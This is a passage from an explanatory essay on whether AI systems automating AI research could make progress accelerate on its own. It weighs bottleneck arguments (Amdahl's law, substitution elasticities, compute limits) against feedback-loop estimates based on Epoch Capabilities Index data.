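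Another way is to check whether the models themselves have started improving faster. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of their pace, but the estimate depends on which release we use to divide the trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. Growth is 1.86 times as fast after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, and 4.28 times as fast if we divide the trend at Opus 4.6 instead. Both figures depend heavily on one model, Mythos Preview, whose score could reflect a larger training run as easily as better research.

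### Why a slow step limits the whole

A very large speed-up in most research tasks may produce a much smaller speed-up in research as a whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI does 80 days of the work ten times as fast, but the other 20 days, spent choosing questions and interpreting results, take as long as before. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed five times.

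Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000. By Amdahl's law, that hundredfold gain would require at least 99% of the work to become faster.

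The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about whole economies, which he describes as chains with weak links. His models turn on how easily a plentiful input can replace a scarce one, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that extra code is useless without extra judgement to go with it. A higher one means that a team can partly make up for poor judgement by writing more code and running more experiments. Here is the same 80/20 project under different elasticities:

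| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if 80% is ten times faster | Speed-up if 80% is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | No limit |
| Infinite | 8.2 times | No limit |

Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The ceiling disappears once the elasticity reaches 1, so the bottleneck reply depends on a number nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

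Computing power is a different kind of bottleneck from human judgement, because better AI doesn't remove it directly. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other development work, and the rest on final training runs. If AI agents propose ten times as many ideas, the company can't test them all without more chips or smaller experiments. Improvements that need little computing power, such as better ways of connecting a finished model to tools, could speed up the most.

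### How reorganising the work could help

The 80/20 calculation assumes that people go on doing their part of the work as before. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb show that this may be wrong, because when a machine takes over some steps, people can spend the time they save on the others. They build on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the quality of a product is the quality of every step multiplied together, as with the bookings in the clinic.

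Suppose Priya divides a 40-hour week equally between choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. With ten hours for each step, she does each one well 60% of the time. The project succeeds only if all four steps go well, which happens 13% of the time (0.6⁴). An AI that is no better than Priya then takes over the code and the experiments, and also does each well 60% of the time. She can now spend 20 hours on each of the other two steps, which raises her success rate on those to 80% and the project's to 23% (0.6² × 0.8²). If the AI did its two steps well only half the time, the project would still succeed 16% of the time (0.5² × 0.8²), more often than when Priya worked alone.

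So partial automation can improve the steps that machines are bad at. But a company might gain little until it automates several tasks together, because only then does it free enough of anyone's time. The gains may therefore arrive in bursts even if the AI improves smoothly.

The slow share can also shrink. If researchers can hand half of the remaining 20% to machines, the maximum speedup rises from fivefold to tenfold, and halving the share again raises it to twentyfold. They don't always need to teach a machine good judgement, because cheap experiments can sometimes take the place of judgement.

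OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. This can happen even if those tasks take no longer than before. In the 100-day project, the slow work takes 20 days both before and after the speed-up, but its share of the time rises from 20% to 71% because the whole project now takes only 28 days. Researchers then have a strong reason to automate the remaining work.

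Judgement may be easier to automate than the results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest. Their AI reviewers never accepted either paper in its final form, and raised many of the right objections. If a model can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use its judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as they use automatic checks in mathematics. But both papers deserved rejection, so the test can't show whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

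### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A one-off speed-up might bring general AI a few years closer. Good's argument promises more, because each better machine is supposed to build the next one faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They follow a gain around the loop:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. Algorithms that need 1% less computing power for the same result add about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
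2. More capable models make research more productive, by some unknown percentage for each point.
3. More productive research finds better algorithms, but improvements get harder to find. In recent years research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually, so each further 1% gain in efficiency has taken about 1% more effort.

The loop sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency increases research effort by more than 1%. That gain adds only 0.065 points, so each full point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

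To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the 15% threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, each point would have raised productivity by only about 4%. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the 16 points.

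But the threshold is uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is ten times. If that estimate is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would exceed but the twofold gain would not. They also expect the value of each point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So the calculation is some evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself by mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

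*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. If each improvement leads to another 0.9 times as large, a first gain of 1 is followed by gains of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total approaches 10. If each gain is 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit until something else runs out. The two cases look nearly the same after one round. The paper concludes that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid without self-amplification.

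An acceleration might not improve every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, and that this would mostly affect work with easily checked results, such as software and mathematics. Such an acceleration would make an uneven system more uneven, which is nearly the opposite of what the fourth step of the argument requires.

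Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power for training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, and no improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also cite evidence that many improvements to algorithms help mostly in very large training runs, so AI might invent them faster than companies could afford to use them.

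Whether narrow progress can spread depends on which ability is missing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn efficiently and update their parameters while in use. Researchers can study much of this ability, called continual learning, on a computer. Touch is harder because, although an AI could design better sensors and learn more from each recording, somebody would still have to build the robots and collect the recordings, and neither task gets ten times faster when programming does. The fourth step is therefore much more plausible for a list of purely mental abilities, like Hendrycks's, than for one that includes physical work.

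### What would favour each side

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is insufficient. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but much less understanding of how far this will accelerate AI itself.

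Both sides expect more code and more agents, so neither helps settle the disagreement. If the bottleneck view is right, coding output will keep multiplying while models improve at about the old rate, and researchers will spend more and more of their time choosing questions, reviewing work and waiting for chips. If the research-automation argument is right, people will have to intervene less often in long tasks, agents will do more of the planning, and the original authors will start to accept papers in tests like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran.

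Full automation isn't a good threshold. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate greatly while people were still involved. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on early warning signs, recommends tracking the pace of software progress and running randomised trials of how much AI helps staff. If these trials randomly assigned researchers an older or a newer model, they could provide the number that Cunningham and colleagues had to guess.

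A faster rise in benchmark scores would be ambiguous evidence of a self-sustaining loop, since companies are also buying more chips each year. If progress sped up at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing, that would be much stronger evidence, but the scores might still rise only in mathematics and programming. For general AI, the key sign would be improvement in the weakest abilities because of research that AI mostly did itself. For example, agents might devise a training method that raised the share of new skills a model keeps each week from 90% to 99%.
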